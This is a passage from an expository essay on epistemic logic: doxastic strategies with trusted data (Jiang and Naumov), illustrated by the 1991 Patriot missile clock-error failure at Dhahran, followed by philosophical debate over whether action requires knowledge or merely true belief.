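For a group of actors $C$, the formula $[C]_X^T\,p$ means that, if the agent trusts $T$, then $X$ informs a doxastic strategy by which $C$ achieves $p$. It is true in a state $w$ when the members of $C$ have some combination of actions $s$ such that $p$ is true in every state $v$ that can be reached as follows:

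1. The move to $v$ starts from a state $u$ that agrees with $w$ on every variable in $X$.
2. Every variable in $T$ is trustworthy in $u$.
3. In $u$, the members of $C$ act as $s$ prescribes, everyone else does anything at all, and the mechanism allows $v$ to come next.
4. Every variable in $T$ is trustworthy in $v$.

The same $s$ has to work from every such $u$, which is the requirement the traveller at the fork couldn't meet. The conditions on $u$ come from the definition of belief. The condition on $v$ is new, and it means the agent trusts its data to be right after the action as well as before.

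Suppose the grower wants the seedlings to live and get some sun. If she sees 30 on a thermometer she trusts, carrying the seedlings outside reaches this goal from every state she considers possible, so it is a doxastic strategy. It is still a doxastic strategy on the cold morning when the thermometer is broken, even though it kills the seedlings.

If $T$ is empty, a doxastic strategy becomes a know-how strategy, because it has to work in every state that agrees with the data. Carrying the seedlings out is not a know-how strategy, but leaving them under glass is one for the more modest goal of keeping them alive.

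Several axioms describe how such plans behave. The Strategic Introspection axiom connects them with beliefs:

$$[C]_X^T\,p \leftrightarrow B_X^T\,[C]_X^T\,p$$

If an agent believes, on the basis of $X$ and its trust in $T$, that it has a doxastic strategy, then it does have one. But having a doxastic strategy only means having a plan one believes in, and the plan may still fail. The grower on the cold morning is right that she has such a strategy but wrong about what it will do to the seedlings.

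Under the Cooperation axiom, if group $C$ has a strategy to ensure that $q$ is true if $p$ is, and group $D$ has a strategy to achieve $p$, then $C$ and $D$ together have a strategy to achieve $q$. The two groups must have no members in common, because one actor can't perform two actions at once.

Jiang and Naumov prove that their axioms are sound and complete. To prove completeness, they construct a game in which actors achieve a goal by voting for it. Each actor also signs its vote by naming a state that agrees with the current one on $X$. The signature represents access to the data, and without it a group could carry out a plan that its data didn't support.

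### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Jiang and Naumov's main example comes from the last days of the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles was protecting the nearby air base.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that engineers had originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed in place, and the Scuds flew at about Mach 5.

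A Patriot battery had to recognise a Scud before it could fire at it. When the radar detected an object that looked like one, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, known as the range gate. The computer classified the object as a Scud and kept tracking it only if it appeared there, so it could not track a Scud if the gate was in the wrong place.

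The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. Its registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so the conversion lost some precision. The loss was proportional to how long the system had been running. GAO gives these figures for its effect:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
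|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system needed the target near the centre of the gate. After eight hours the gate had shifted by 20%, and officials told GAO that a shift of 50% or more made tracking impossible. The shift reaches 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100. The distances in the table assume a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than Mach 5. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for tracking.

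Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army received Israeli data that revealed the 20% shift. Officials thought few other users ran their systems for eight hours at a time, but they released a correction on 16 February. They did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

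### Where the false value came from

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), Skeel explains why the battery can't have failed only because its clock ran a third of a second behind, although GAO's table suggests that it did.

The program multiplied the clock's count of tenths of a second by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, so the computer cut it short. The stored value was too small by one part in $2^{20}$, or about one part in a million. Over a hundred hours, or 360,000 seconds, that error adds up to 0.3433 seconds.

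To predict where a missile will be, a computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses a second apart, the error is a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

Skeel learned that programmers had modified the software for the Gulf conflict so that it could deal with fast missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time converted by the old routine from a time converted by the new one. The errors no longer cancelled, and after 100 hours the calculated interval was too long by the full 0.3433 seconds. The old routine would have done almost no harm if the program had used it everywhere.

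The radar measured the Scud's position and velocity correctly, and the clock counted tenths of a second correctly, but the system calculated the interval incorrectly. The step that placed the range gate used that interval as an input, just as it used the velocity. A plan's inputs therefore include the results of earlier computation, and testing only the radar and the clock would not have revealed the error.

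Jiang and Naumov attribute the 0.34 seconds to a difference between the radar's clock and the launcher's, whereas Skeel describes a single clock and two conversions. They also write that the system pointed the missile launcher in a completely wrong direction. This is a mistake, because GAO found that the battery never engaged the Scud. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* likewise reported that the crews fired no Patriots as the Scud came down, and put the number of wounded at 97. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, adds that the crew expected the missile because a unit in front of them had tracked it as it passed, but they saw no sign of it on their own equipment.

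The battery used the false interval to decide where to look, and as a result it did nothing. This kind of failure is harder for a crew to notice than a missile flying the wrong way.

### The formal model of the failure

The formal model still holds after the correction. It has one actor, the Patriot, and three data variables: the Scud's position $x$, its velocity $v$, and the time $t$ since the radar measured them. There are two states before the action, d1 and d2, and two outcomes, one of which is the destruction of the Scud. The position and velocity are trustworthy in every state, and the time is trustworthy in every state except d1, the actual state. All three variables have the same values in d1 as in d2, so the data can't distinguish them.

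| State before the action | Time value | Result of the first action | Result of the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 (actual) | wrong | Scud gets through | battery destroys Scud |
| d2 | right | battery destroys Scud | Scud gets through |

Jiang and Naumov state only one of these four results, that the first action destroys the Scud in d2. Their account requires the other three. The first action failed in d1, but they hold that the Patriot was capable of intercepting the Scud, so the second action must work there. The second action must fail in d2, because otherwise the battery could have chosen it without needing to trust the time.

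Without trust, the battery is in the traveller's position at the fork. Its data show that one of the two actions will work but not which one. If it trusts all three variables, it disregards d1. Only d2 is left, and the first action works there, so in the actual state

$$[\text{Patriot}]_{x,v,t}^{x,v,t}\,(\text{the Scud is destroyed})$$

is true. To fit GAO's findings, the first action should be "search the area calculated from $t$ and fire at whatever Scud is there". The second is the same with the correct time. The computer followed the first plan to the letter, and in d1 that meant searching the wrong piece of sky.

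### What the guarantee requires

Jiang and Naumov write that doxastic strategies are "guaranteed to work" if the trusted data are also trustworthy. The definition shows exactly what this takes. Suppose that $[C]_X^T\,p$ is true in the actual state $w$, and let $s$ be a combination of actions that makes it true. Since $w$ agrees with itself on $X$, it can serve as the state $u$ in the definition. It follows that $p$ will be true in the next state $v$, provided that four conditions hold:

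1. Every variable in $T$ is trustworthy before the action, in $w$.
2. Every variable in $T$ is trustworthy after the action, in $v$.
3. The members of $C$ actually carry out $s$.
4. The mechanism includes the move that actually takes place, from $w$ to $v$.

At Dhahran the data were already wrong before the action, so the guarantee never applied.

Carrying out $s$ can go wrong because the formula states only that a suitable $s$ exists, and there may be more than one. Suppose the grower and her assistant are carrying a long bench of seedlings and have to get it round a shed. They can both go left or both go right, and either plan works. If she follows one plan and he follows the other, they drop the bench, even though each is doing their part of a good plan. Correct data doesn't prevent this, so they also have to agree on a plan.

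The condition on the mechanism concerns the model rather than the data. In the Patriot model, the first action always destroys the Scud when the time is correct. On 15 February, ten days before the attack, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds engaged. GAO's later review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9% of launches, and weaker evidence for another 16% of engagements. The Army hadn't collected the performance data needed to calculate a success rate, so these figures don't show that the other launches failed. Still, nobody had grounds for a model in which a Patriot with correct data never misses.

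Suppose we add the missing move, in which the battery has the right time, fires, and misses. The formula above is then false in both d1 and d2. However much the battery trusts its data, it has no doxastic strategy for destroying the Scud, though it may still have one for tracking it. Tracking is a much weaker plan than the one Jiang and Naumov describe, but it is probably closer to what correct data could have guaranteed.

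The same condition covers games that end. If $s$ ends the game from every state that the agent considers possible, there is no next state $v$, so nothing can violate the definition and $s$ counts as a strategy to achieve anything. Naumov and Tao avoid this by assuming that a game never halts, which gives them an axiom that no group has a strategy to achieve a contradiction. Jiang and Naumov drop this assumption. Something always happens next in a real greenhouse, so a model that includes every real move would have no such endings.

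### Data that are wrong but harmless

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If some variable in $T$ is untrustworthy, the plan may still succeed, for example when a broken thermometer happens to show the correct temperature.

According to GAO's figures, after eight hours the time was off by 0.0275 seconds and the gate had moved by 55 metres, but the Scud was still inside it. A battery in that condition could still track its target as planned, but the plan's guarantee would already have lapsed because the data were false.

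A time value could also be called trustworthy if it is accurate enough for its purpose. This seems the more sensible way to build a model, because almost no measurement is exactly right. By this definition, the time at Dhahran was trustworthy for about the first 20 hours and untrustworthy afterwards. The error grew at the same rate from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the 20-hour limit depends on the width of the gate and the speed of the target. The same value might have been trustworthy for tracking an aircraft. Whoever writes the list of trustworthy variables therefore has to know what the plan will use them for.

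### The price of trusting more

The Monotonicity axiom holds for plans as well as for beliefs. If $T'$ includes $T$, $X'$ includes $X$, and $C'$ includes $C$, then

$$[C]_X^T\,p \to [C']_{X'}^{T'}\,p$$

An agent never loses a plan by trusting more data, and it often gains some. A grower who trusts nothing can keep her seedlings alive by leaving them indoors. If she trusts the thermometer, she can also give them a day in the sun. If she trusts the evening weather forecast too, she can leave them out overnight and avoid carrying them back in. Each plan offers more than the last but is guaranteed in fewer worlds. The overnight plan is guaranteed to be safe only if the thermometer and the forecast are both right.

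Monotonicity makes it easy to overstate what a plan depends on. It implies that the grower who trusts everything still has the plan of leaving the seedlings in, but the formula for that plan now lists the thermometer and the forecast as assumptions, even though the plan would work without either of them. To compare two plans, one should find the smallest trusted set that supports each.

Joint plans collect assumptions in the same way. Suppose the assistant trusts a timer on the hose and has a plan to get the seedlings watered, while the grower trusts the thermometer and has a plan that will make the seedlings thrive if they are watered. The Cooperation axiom applies only to plans with the same $X$ and the same $T$, so we must first use Monotonicity to enlarge these sets until they are the same for both plans. The combined plan then depends on both the timer and the thermometer. In a large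 organisation where each department trusts its own sources, a joint plan may depend on dozens of them, and it may be that nobody knows the full list.

Trusting too many variables can also make the guarantee useless. If no state that agrees with the data has every variable in $T$ trustworthy, as when the grower trusts two thermometers that disagree, then every action counts as a doxastic strategy for every goal. This is the equivalent, for plans, of believing everything. Jiang and Naumov need this case in their proof that the Strategic Introspection axiom is sound.

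### Trust before the action and after it

The definition requires the same set $T$ to be trustworthy before and after the action. Jiang and Naumov also describe a version with two sets, $[C]_X^{A,P}\,p$, in which the variables in $A$ must be trustworthy before the action (*ex ante*) and those in $P$ after it (*ex post*). The original operator is the case where both sets are $T$.

In their example, a body of 25 members is about to vote on a regulation by paper ballot. A tallyman will count the ballots and announce the number of yes votes, $n$, and the regulation passes if $n$ is more than 12. A newspaper has asked all the members how they plan to vote. Ten plan to vote yes, ten no, and five are undecided, including Alice, Bob and Cathy.

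If these three vote yes, there will be at least 13 yes votes, whatever the other two undecided members do. If they vote no, there will be at least 13 no votes and therefore at most 12 yes votes. So the three of them can decide the matter either way, but only if the newspaper's figures are right and the tallyman counts correctly. With *yea* for the newspaper's count of yes votes,

$$[\text{Alice, Bob, Cathy}]_{yea}^{\{yea\},\{n\}}\,(\text{the regulation passes})$$

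is true. The variable *yea* is both the data they use and the data they have to trust beforehand. The variable $n$ doesn't exist in any useful sense until the vote is over, so they can trust it only *ex post*.

Removing any of these parts makes the formula false. Without *yea* in the subscript, a strategy may exist, but the three have no data from which to learn that it does. If they have the newspaper's figure but don't trust it, for all they know only five members plan to vote yes and their three votes won't be enough. And if they don't trust the count, 13 yes votes might be announced as 12.

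In the formal setting, a strategy has to work whatever the actors outside the group do. If all 25 members are actors who can vote as they please, the ten who told the newspaper they would vote yes might all vote no, so Alice, Bob and Cathy have no strategy. The example works only if a trustworthy newspaper figure means that those ten will vote yes as they said. Formally, either their votes are part of the state or the mechanism has no move in which they vote otherwise.

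Jiang and Naumov don't say which of the Patriot's variables belong in which set, because they had no access to its code. They believe their soundness and completeness results carry over to the version with two sets, but they haven't checked the details.

### Plans that spoil their own data

Requiring trust after the action has a strange consequence, which follows from the definition but is not one of Jiang and Naumov's results.

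Suppose that the grower trusts her thermometer and considers smashing it with a hammer. In every possible next state, the thermometer is broken and so untrustworthy. The definition requires $p$ to be true in every next state where $T$ is trustworthy, and since there are no such states, the condition holds for any $p$. Smashing the thermometer therefore counts as a doxastic strategy for keeping the seedlings alive and also for killing them.

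The grower's beliefs here are consistent before she acts, unlike in the case of the two thermometers that disagree. She believes that it is hot and doesn't believe that it is cold. Only her plans have gone wrong, because one available action always makes the trusted data untrustworthy.

The guarantee is still correct, but only vacuously, because it applies only if the thermometer is trustworthy afterwards, and it won't be. An agent that carried out the first doxastic strategy it found could therefore end up smashing the thermometer with a hammer. The Patriot model would have a similar problem if Jiang and Naumov had marked the time as untrustworthy in both outcomes instead of trustworthy in both. Each of the two actions would then have counted as a strategy for destroying the Scud.

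Requiring trust only *ex ante*, with $P$ empty, removes the problem. The definition then considers every state that can follow from a trustworthy one, including those where the thermometer is broken, so smashing it counts as a strategy only for what that action brings about. But this requirement is too strong for the vote. If Alice, Bob and Cathy may not assume that the tallyman will count correctly, they have no strategy at all. If they may assume it, then so may a member who plans to burn the ballots before the count. Burning the ballots would then count as a strategy for passing the regulation, even though the announced $n$ would be made up in every outcome.

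Dropping *ex post* trust also costs an axiom. By the Public Belief axiom, anything that is true in every state where $T$ is trustworthy will, for an agent that trusts $T$, be true after any action:

$$B_{\varnothing}^T\,p \to [\varnothing]_{\varnothing}^T\,p$$

The empty brackets mean that no actor has to do anything in particular. Let $p$ be "the reading matches the weather". Then $p is true whenever the thermometer is trustworthy, but if trust applies only before the action, $p$ may be false afterwards. In the version with two sets, Jiang and Naumov therefore restate the axiom with $T$ in the *ex post* position.

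A more selective remedy would keep *ex post* trust and also require that, from each starting state the agent considers, the plan has at least one possible outcome in which the trusted data are still trustworthy. Voting yes would pass this test, because the tallyman may count correctly, while burning the ballots or smashing the thermometer would fail it. The remedy would violate Monotonicity, because an agent that came to trust one more variable would lose any plan that always spoiled that variable. That seems acceptable, since a plan that destroys the data it relies on should look worse to an agent that trusts those data.

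Actions that repair data raise the opposite problem. Switching the Patriot off and on would have reset the clock and removed the error. But an agent that trusts the time considers only states where the time is already right, and in those states a restart gains nothing and puts the battery out of action for a minute or more. As long as the time stays in $T$, the reason to restart has to come from someone who doesn't assume the time is right, such as the Israeli crews who recorded the shift.

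### More than one step

All of this concerns a single move, but an actual Patriot engagement has several: the radar searches, the computer places the gate, the radar looks again, and the battery fires. Saǧlam describes how the ground station then sends corrections to the interceptor in flight. Jiang and Naumov suspected something like this and write that modelling it would take games with many steps, whereas theirs have one.

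Their language can partly do this, because it allows one strategy to be nested inside another. The formula $[C]_X^T\,[C]_X^T\,p$ means that the group has a strategy for reaching a state in which it will have a strategy for $p$. The grower might carry her seedlings out at noon so that she can decide in the evening, from a new reading, whether to bring them in. The thermometer then has to be trustworthy at noon, in the evening, and after the evening's decision.

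A string of single steps still isn't quite a plan, because agents forget. Naumov and Tao put the traveller at an earlier crossroads, where turning left leads to the fork where the left road is good, and turning right leads to the fork where the right road is good. Turning left twice would put her on a good road. But in their logic an agent remembers only what its present state records, and the two forks look the same, so when she reaches one she can't tell which way she came or which road to take. She would need a note of her first turn, and that note would be one more piece of data to trust.

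## Whether a plan needs knowledge or only true belief

A doxastic strategy is based on belief, and the grower's strategy killed her seedlings even though her reasoning was sound. One response is that belief is too weak a basis for a plan, and she should have acted only on what she knew. The opposite response is that a plan needs only true belief, because the seedlings would have lived if her belief had been true, however she came to hold it.

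### Conditions that must hold every time

The argument that a plan needs knowledge is clearest for tasks with a condition that must hold every time. For example, a bank may require its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) imagines a machine that loses its connection to the bank and refuses to pay Alice, who has plenty of money. The bank's rule concerns only her balance, not the machine's information, but a machine that paid her without access to her balance would also pay somebody with an empty account.

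Moses calls the general point the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a fact is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent's knowledge of that fact is too. A fact is a necessary condition for an action if, in every possible course of events, it is true whenever the agent performs the action. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the agent's local state, meaning the information it can use to choose its actions, is the same as it is now. This definition matches data-informed knowledge, so the principle applies to cash machines as well as people.

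The proof also assumes that the agent's local state alone determines whether she acts. Suppose this is true of the grower, and that she never carries her seedlings out in the cold in any possible world. If she carries them out in one world, she also does so in every world where she has the same information. It must be hot in all of those worlds, so whenever she carries the seedlings out, she knows that it is hot.

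The grower's actual rule doesn't meet the first assumption. She carries the seedlings out whenever the display shows 30, and it also shows 30 in w2, where it is cold. Heat is therefore not a necessary condition for her action. If she has only the reading to go on, the only way to make heat necessary is to leave the seedlings inside when the display shows 30.

Moses's other main example shows that having the right answer isn't enough for such a task. Four agents in a row each start with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest of the four and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that Agent 2 has 100. In fact 100 is the largest, so printing it would be correct. But Agent 1 has to wait, because it might have received the same message if Agent 3 had 150, and printing 100 would then be wrong.

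How much Agent 1 learns from a message depends on what the other agents do. If each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has received, a single message from Agent 2 is enough. But if Agent 1 can't rule out a fifth agent, it may have to wait even after it has seen all four numbers.

Whether an agent knows something also depends on what can go wrong. Moses applies his definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. A switch in the on position "knows" that the lamp is lit if the bulb, plug and cord can never fail, but not if the bulb can burn out. An engineer who forgets that bulbs burn out will therefore wrongly conclude that a real switch knows the lamp is lit. Similarly, the grower would know that it was hot if thermometers never broke.

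Plans with several actors require more knowledge. Suppose the grower and her assistant can only lift a bench of seedlings together, and he lifts only if it is hot. By the principle, he must know that it is hot. She lifts only when he does, so his knowing this is also a necessary condition for her lifting, and she must know that he knows. The argument repeats without end. Moses proves that actors who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of every necessary condition, meaning that each knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on.

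The theorem applies only to conditions without exceptions. Moses remarks that if a society jails only guilty people, its judges must know that the people they jail are guilty. Real courts sometimes jail innocent people, so guilt is not a necessary condition there, and the theorem does not imply that judges must know it. Similarly, Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, consider knowledge too strong a precondition when agents may be faulty, and replace it with something closer to belief.

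### Knowing what to do

An agent also has to know which action to take. In the 1980s, the artificial intelligence researcher Robert Moore illustrated this with a safe. Anyone can turn the dial, but a person who doesn't know the combination can't plan to open the safe by dialling it.

Later researchers turned this into explicit requirements called knowledge preconditions. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, which adapts observations by Morgenstern, starts by requiring agents to know recipes for the acts they perform. The knowledge needed for a complex act derives from the knowledge needed for its simpler component acts. These requirements apply to descriptions of acts. For example, "dial the combination" and "dial 35-12-7" may describe the same hand movements, but a burglar may know how to follow only the second instruction.

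Logics of know-how similarly require one action that works in every state the agent can't rule out. The traveller at the fork doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a burglar who dials a safe's combination at random. If the safe opens, the burglar has opened it without knowing how, because know-how requires success in every course of events in which the agent uses it, not only in the one that actually occurred.

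### A rule about reasons

Designers can use Moses's principle to determine what a correct system must achieve. Some philosophers go further and hold that every agent should act only on what it knows. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, propose that one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. They add that knowing it is enough when the best option depends on whether it is true. The grower faces such a choice, since she should carry the seedlings out if it is hot and leave them in if it is cold.

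Much of their evidence comes from how people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant, and Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street. Sarah can complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another, a sous-chef has orders to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he looks incompetent, even if it is done.

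Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery example is harder for a defender of true belief to explain. Someone pays a dollar for one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 first prize, then gets an offer of one cent for the ticket. The owner reasons, "I will lose, so the ticket will bring me nothing, so I should take the cent." This reasoning is absurd, although the belief that the ticket will lose is very probably true. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the absurdity by saying that the owner doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

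People often have to act without knowing everything they would like to. Suppose a driver at a fork thinks the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that turning left can be rational, but they say her reason should be something she knows, such as that three of the five people she asked said "left". The grower could likewise base her choice on knowing that the display shows 30 and that the thermometer has usually been right. She would then at least have to consider how often it fails.

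Hawthorne and Stanley's rule uses a weaker sense of "knowledge" than Moses does. Most people would say that a grower who reads a working thermometer in w1 knows that it is hot. By Moses's definition she doesn't, because she has the same information in w2. Hawthorne and Stanley's rule therefore lets her treat the heat as a reason in w1 but not in w2, although she can't tell the two worlds apart. They accept that a person can break the rule without being able to know it, and say that such a person has an excuse.

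### The road to Larissa

The best-known argument that true belief is enough comes from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. He argues that the second man is just as good a guide as long as his opinion is right.

Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the right way, while a man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that anyone whose opinion is always right will always find it. Meno accepts this too easily, because he was asking how often the opinion would be right, and Socrates has considered only the occasions when it is.

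In 1927, the philosopher Frank Ramsey connected truth more closely to success. If a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar, its behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful exactly when *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) explains how J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs in 1990. For Whyte, a belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire, whatever that desire is. For example, the belief that there are cookies in the cupboard is true under the conditions that make reaching into the cupboard a good way to get cookies.

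Philosophers call this theory success semantics. It explains what a belief is about and isn't a rule for choosing actions. But if it is right, a belief contributes to success by being true, and how the belief was formed doesn't matter.

A true belief doesn't guarantee success even once. Simon Blackburn objected that an agent with one true belief may also have any number of false ones that misdirect the action. The usual reply is to consider many actions that share a belief and work out what that belief contributes to each, much as one solves simultaneous equations. That reply doesn't address obstacles the agent has never thought about. Robert Brandom pointed out that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's version, someone is right about where the cookies are but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked.

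Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay convincingly replies that people often try things they think may fail, so they don't need this belief to act. If Whyte instead defines the belief as whatever further belief would guarantee success if true, the guarantee is true by definition and explains nothing.

Nanay limits the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide movement, and says only that an action is more likely to go well if those states are correct. Even this may be too optimistic. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the revised theories still have unsolved problems. As with the Patriot battery, the grower's plan also needs a correct account of what its actions can lead to, since a true belief about the heat won't save seedlings from slugs.

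### Right by luck

In world w3, an agent can have a true belief without knowledge, because it is hot and the broken thermometer happens to show 30. OpenStax's *Knowledge* recounts a similar example from Bertrand Russell in 1948, in which a man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. He forms a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. The Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti had earlier described a traveller who sees a mirage of water in a valley where there really is water.

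Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. The grower in w3 is in the same position if she had good reason to rely on her thermometer.

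Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, call a true belief lucky if the logic allows someone to hold that belief when it is false. They show that the logic S5, which includes negative introspection, allows no lucky beliefs. Defining knowledge as true belief gives exactly S4.4, a slightly weaker logic. So a logician who rejects negative introspection and accepts only S4.4 or a weaker logic has no axioms that distinguish the grower's knowledge from a lucky guess.

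This definition of luck is so strict that the grower counts as lucky even in w1, where her thermometer works, because an ordinary logic of belief allows false beliefs about the weather. Robert Nozick's account of knowledge separates w1 from w3. *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock* (Williams, 2017) discusses one of its conditions, sensitivity, which requires roughly that the person would not have had the belief if it had been false. In w1, a cold morning would have produced a low reading, and the grower would not have believed that it was hot. In w3, if the display has stuck at 30, she would have believed it anyway. Williams argues that some cases of ignorance meet all of Nozick's conditions for knowledge.

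The table applies both meanings of "knowledge" to the three worlds in which the display shows 30.

| World | Is her belief that it is hot true? | Does she know it in the everyday sense? | Does she know it in Moses's sense? | Seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | no | live |
| w2 | no | no | no | die |
| w3 | yes, by luck | no | no | live |

The seedlings live exactly when her belief is true, so Socrates is right about any single morning. But suppose the thermometer is stuck at 30 and six of the next ten mornings are hot. If she carries out a fresh tray each morning, six trays live and four die, although she had the same reading and the same reasons every time.

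The disagreement therefore depends on whether one is assessing a single action or every occasion that looks the same to the agent. On a single occasion, a plan succeeds if the beliefs behind it are true and nothing else goes wrong. A guarantee must cover every occasion the agent can't tell apart, so it needs a source that is right on all of them. Likewise, if all 10,000 owners in the lottery sell their tickets for a cent each, 9,999 of them are better off by a cent, but together they have sold a $5,000 prize for $100.

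### What true belief lacks

Socrates then explains why people value knowledge more than true opinion even though both guide equally well. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works ran away unless somebody tied them down. True opinions are useful while people hold them, but people soon lose them unless they tie them down with "causal reasoning", which turns them into knowledge.

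Knowledge has an advantage over true opinion in any plan that takes time. A guide with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa may abandon that opinion when the road bends or a stranger points the other way, while one who knows why the road is right is more likely to keep going. Socrates still says that true opinion is just as useful for action. He suggests that statesmen such as Themistocles relied on it and, because they lacked knowledge, could not make others like themselves.

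The grower in w3 has the opposite problem, because her opinion stays the same when the temperature changes. For example, she waits for the reading on a stuck display to drop before she brings the seedlings in. Holding her opinion more firmly would make things worse. She needs a source whose readings follow the temperature, so that she changes her mind when it changes.

Tang's *Ramsey's Reliabilism* describes a 1929 note in which Ramsey, the founder of success semantics, defined knowledge as belief that is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. Ramsey had already argued in 1926 that one can praise or blame an opinion taken by itself only for being true or false, but can also praise or blame it indirectly by assessing the habit that produced it. He thus judged single opinions by their truth and habits by their reliability, which is roughly the approach that the stuck thermometer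 example supports.

It's unclear, though, whether to assess the grower's good habit of reading thermometers or the bad one of reading this particular thermometer since last night. Ramsey also used "certain" to mean certain enough for practical purposes, and he thought a process could give knowledge if it led to the truth in the overwhelming majority of cases. A grower who relies on such a process will still lose a tray occasionally.

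### Objections to the knowledge rule

None of this affects Moses's theorem, which covers every occasion. Hawthorne and Stanley's rule is more vulnerable because it applies to single actions. But they can accept that the seedlings live in w3 and still say that the grower used a bad reason, since she didn't know it was hot.

In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) tests this reply with a case like w3. A woman has arranged to meet her partner for lunch, and the railway's website lists an express at 12.20. A hacker has replaced all the timetables with last season's, but by luck there was a 12.20 express then too. Her belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Brown thinks that the woman may still rely on it, and that her partner wouldn't criticise her even if he found out about the hacker.

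Hawthorne and Stanley could answer that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Brown replies with a man who buys beer on his way home but no potatoes. He believed the household had run out of potatoes because he had seen them on a shopping list. His belief was true, but the children had made up the list as a game, so he didn't know that there were no potatoes. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying he didn't know, because he should have acted on what he reasonably believed. An excuse for breaking the rule doesn't help here, because his mistake was to leave out a premise that the rule excludes.

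Brown concludes that the standard varies with the situation. It is sometimes lower than knowledge and sometimes higher, as when a mother tells her daughter that she shouldn't have left a party so late without being certain there would be a bus.

Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, asks what could be wrong with acting on a true and reasonable belief. Audrey owes Coop ten dollars and repays him while they are travelling through a place full of counterfeit notes. Her own notes are genuine, and she is unaware of the fakes. On the usual view of such cases, she doesn't know that she has repaid the debt, but Coop has no reason to care. Acting on a false belief may do harm, and acting on an unreasonable one may be negligent. Littlejohn can't see any other fault in what Audrey does.

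These objections seem right about single actions. Audrey did nothing wrong, and it would be odd to say the grower in w3 owes anyone an excuse for her healthy seedlings. Requiring knowledge makes more sense for a way of acting that will be repeated. If Audrey had to pay a hundred debts in the land of fake notes, her creditors would want her to check her money.

Another of Littlejohn's objections is less successful. A prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. George is escaping, but he has surrounded himself with actors dressed as prisoners. The guard reasonably and correctly believes that George is an escaping prisoner but doesn't know it. The guard ought to shoot George under the order, but Littlejohn argues that he ought not to under the knowledge rule, which looks like a contradiction.

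But Moses's principle shows that the order causes trouble even without the knowledge rule. If the guard can't tell George from an actor, he will respond to both in the same way. If he shoots, he will sometimes shoot an actor, and if he holds his fire, George will escape. Either way he will sometimes disobey, unless the prison gives him a way to tell prisoners and actors apart.

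## Judging an agent by its choices, given what it believes

A more lenient way to judge the prison guard is to ask only whether he chose correctly given what he believed, and to treat the accuracy of his beliefs as a separate matter. By this standard, the grower chose correctly on the morning her seedlings died, because she believed it was hot.

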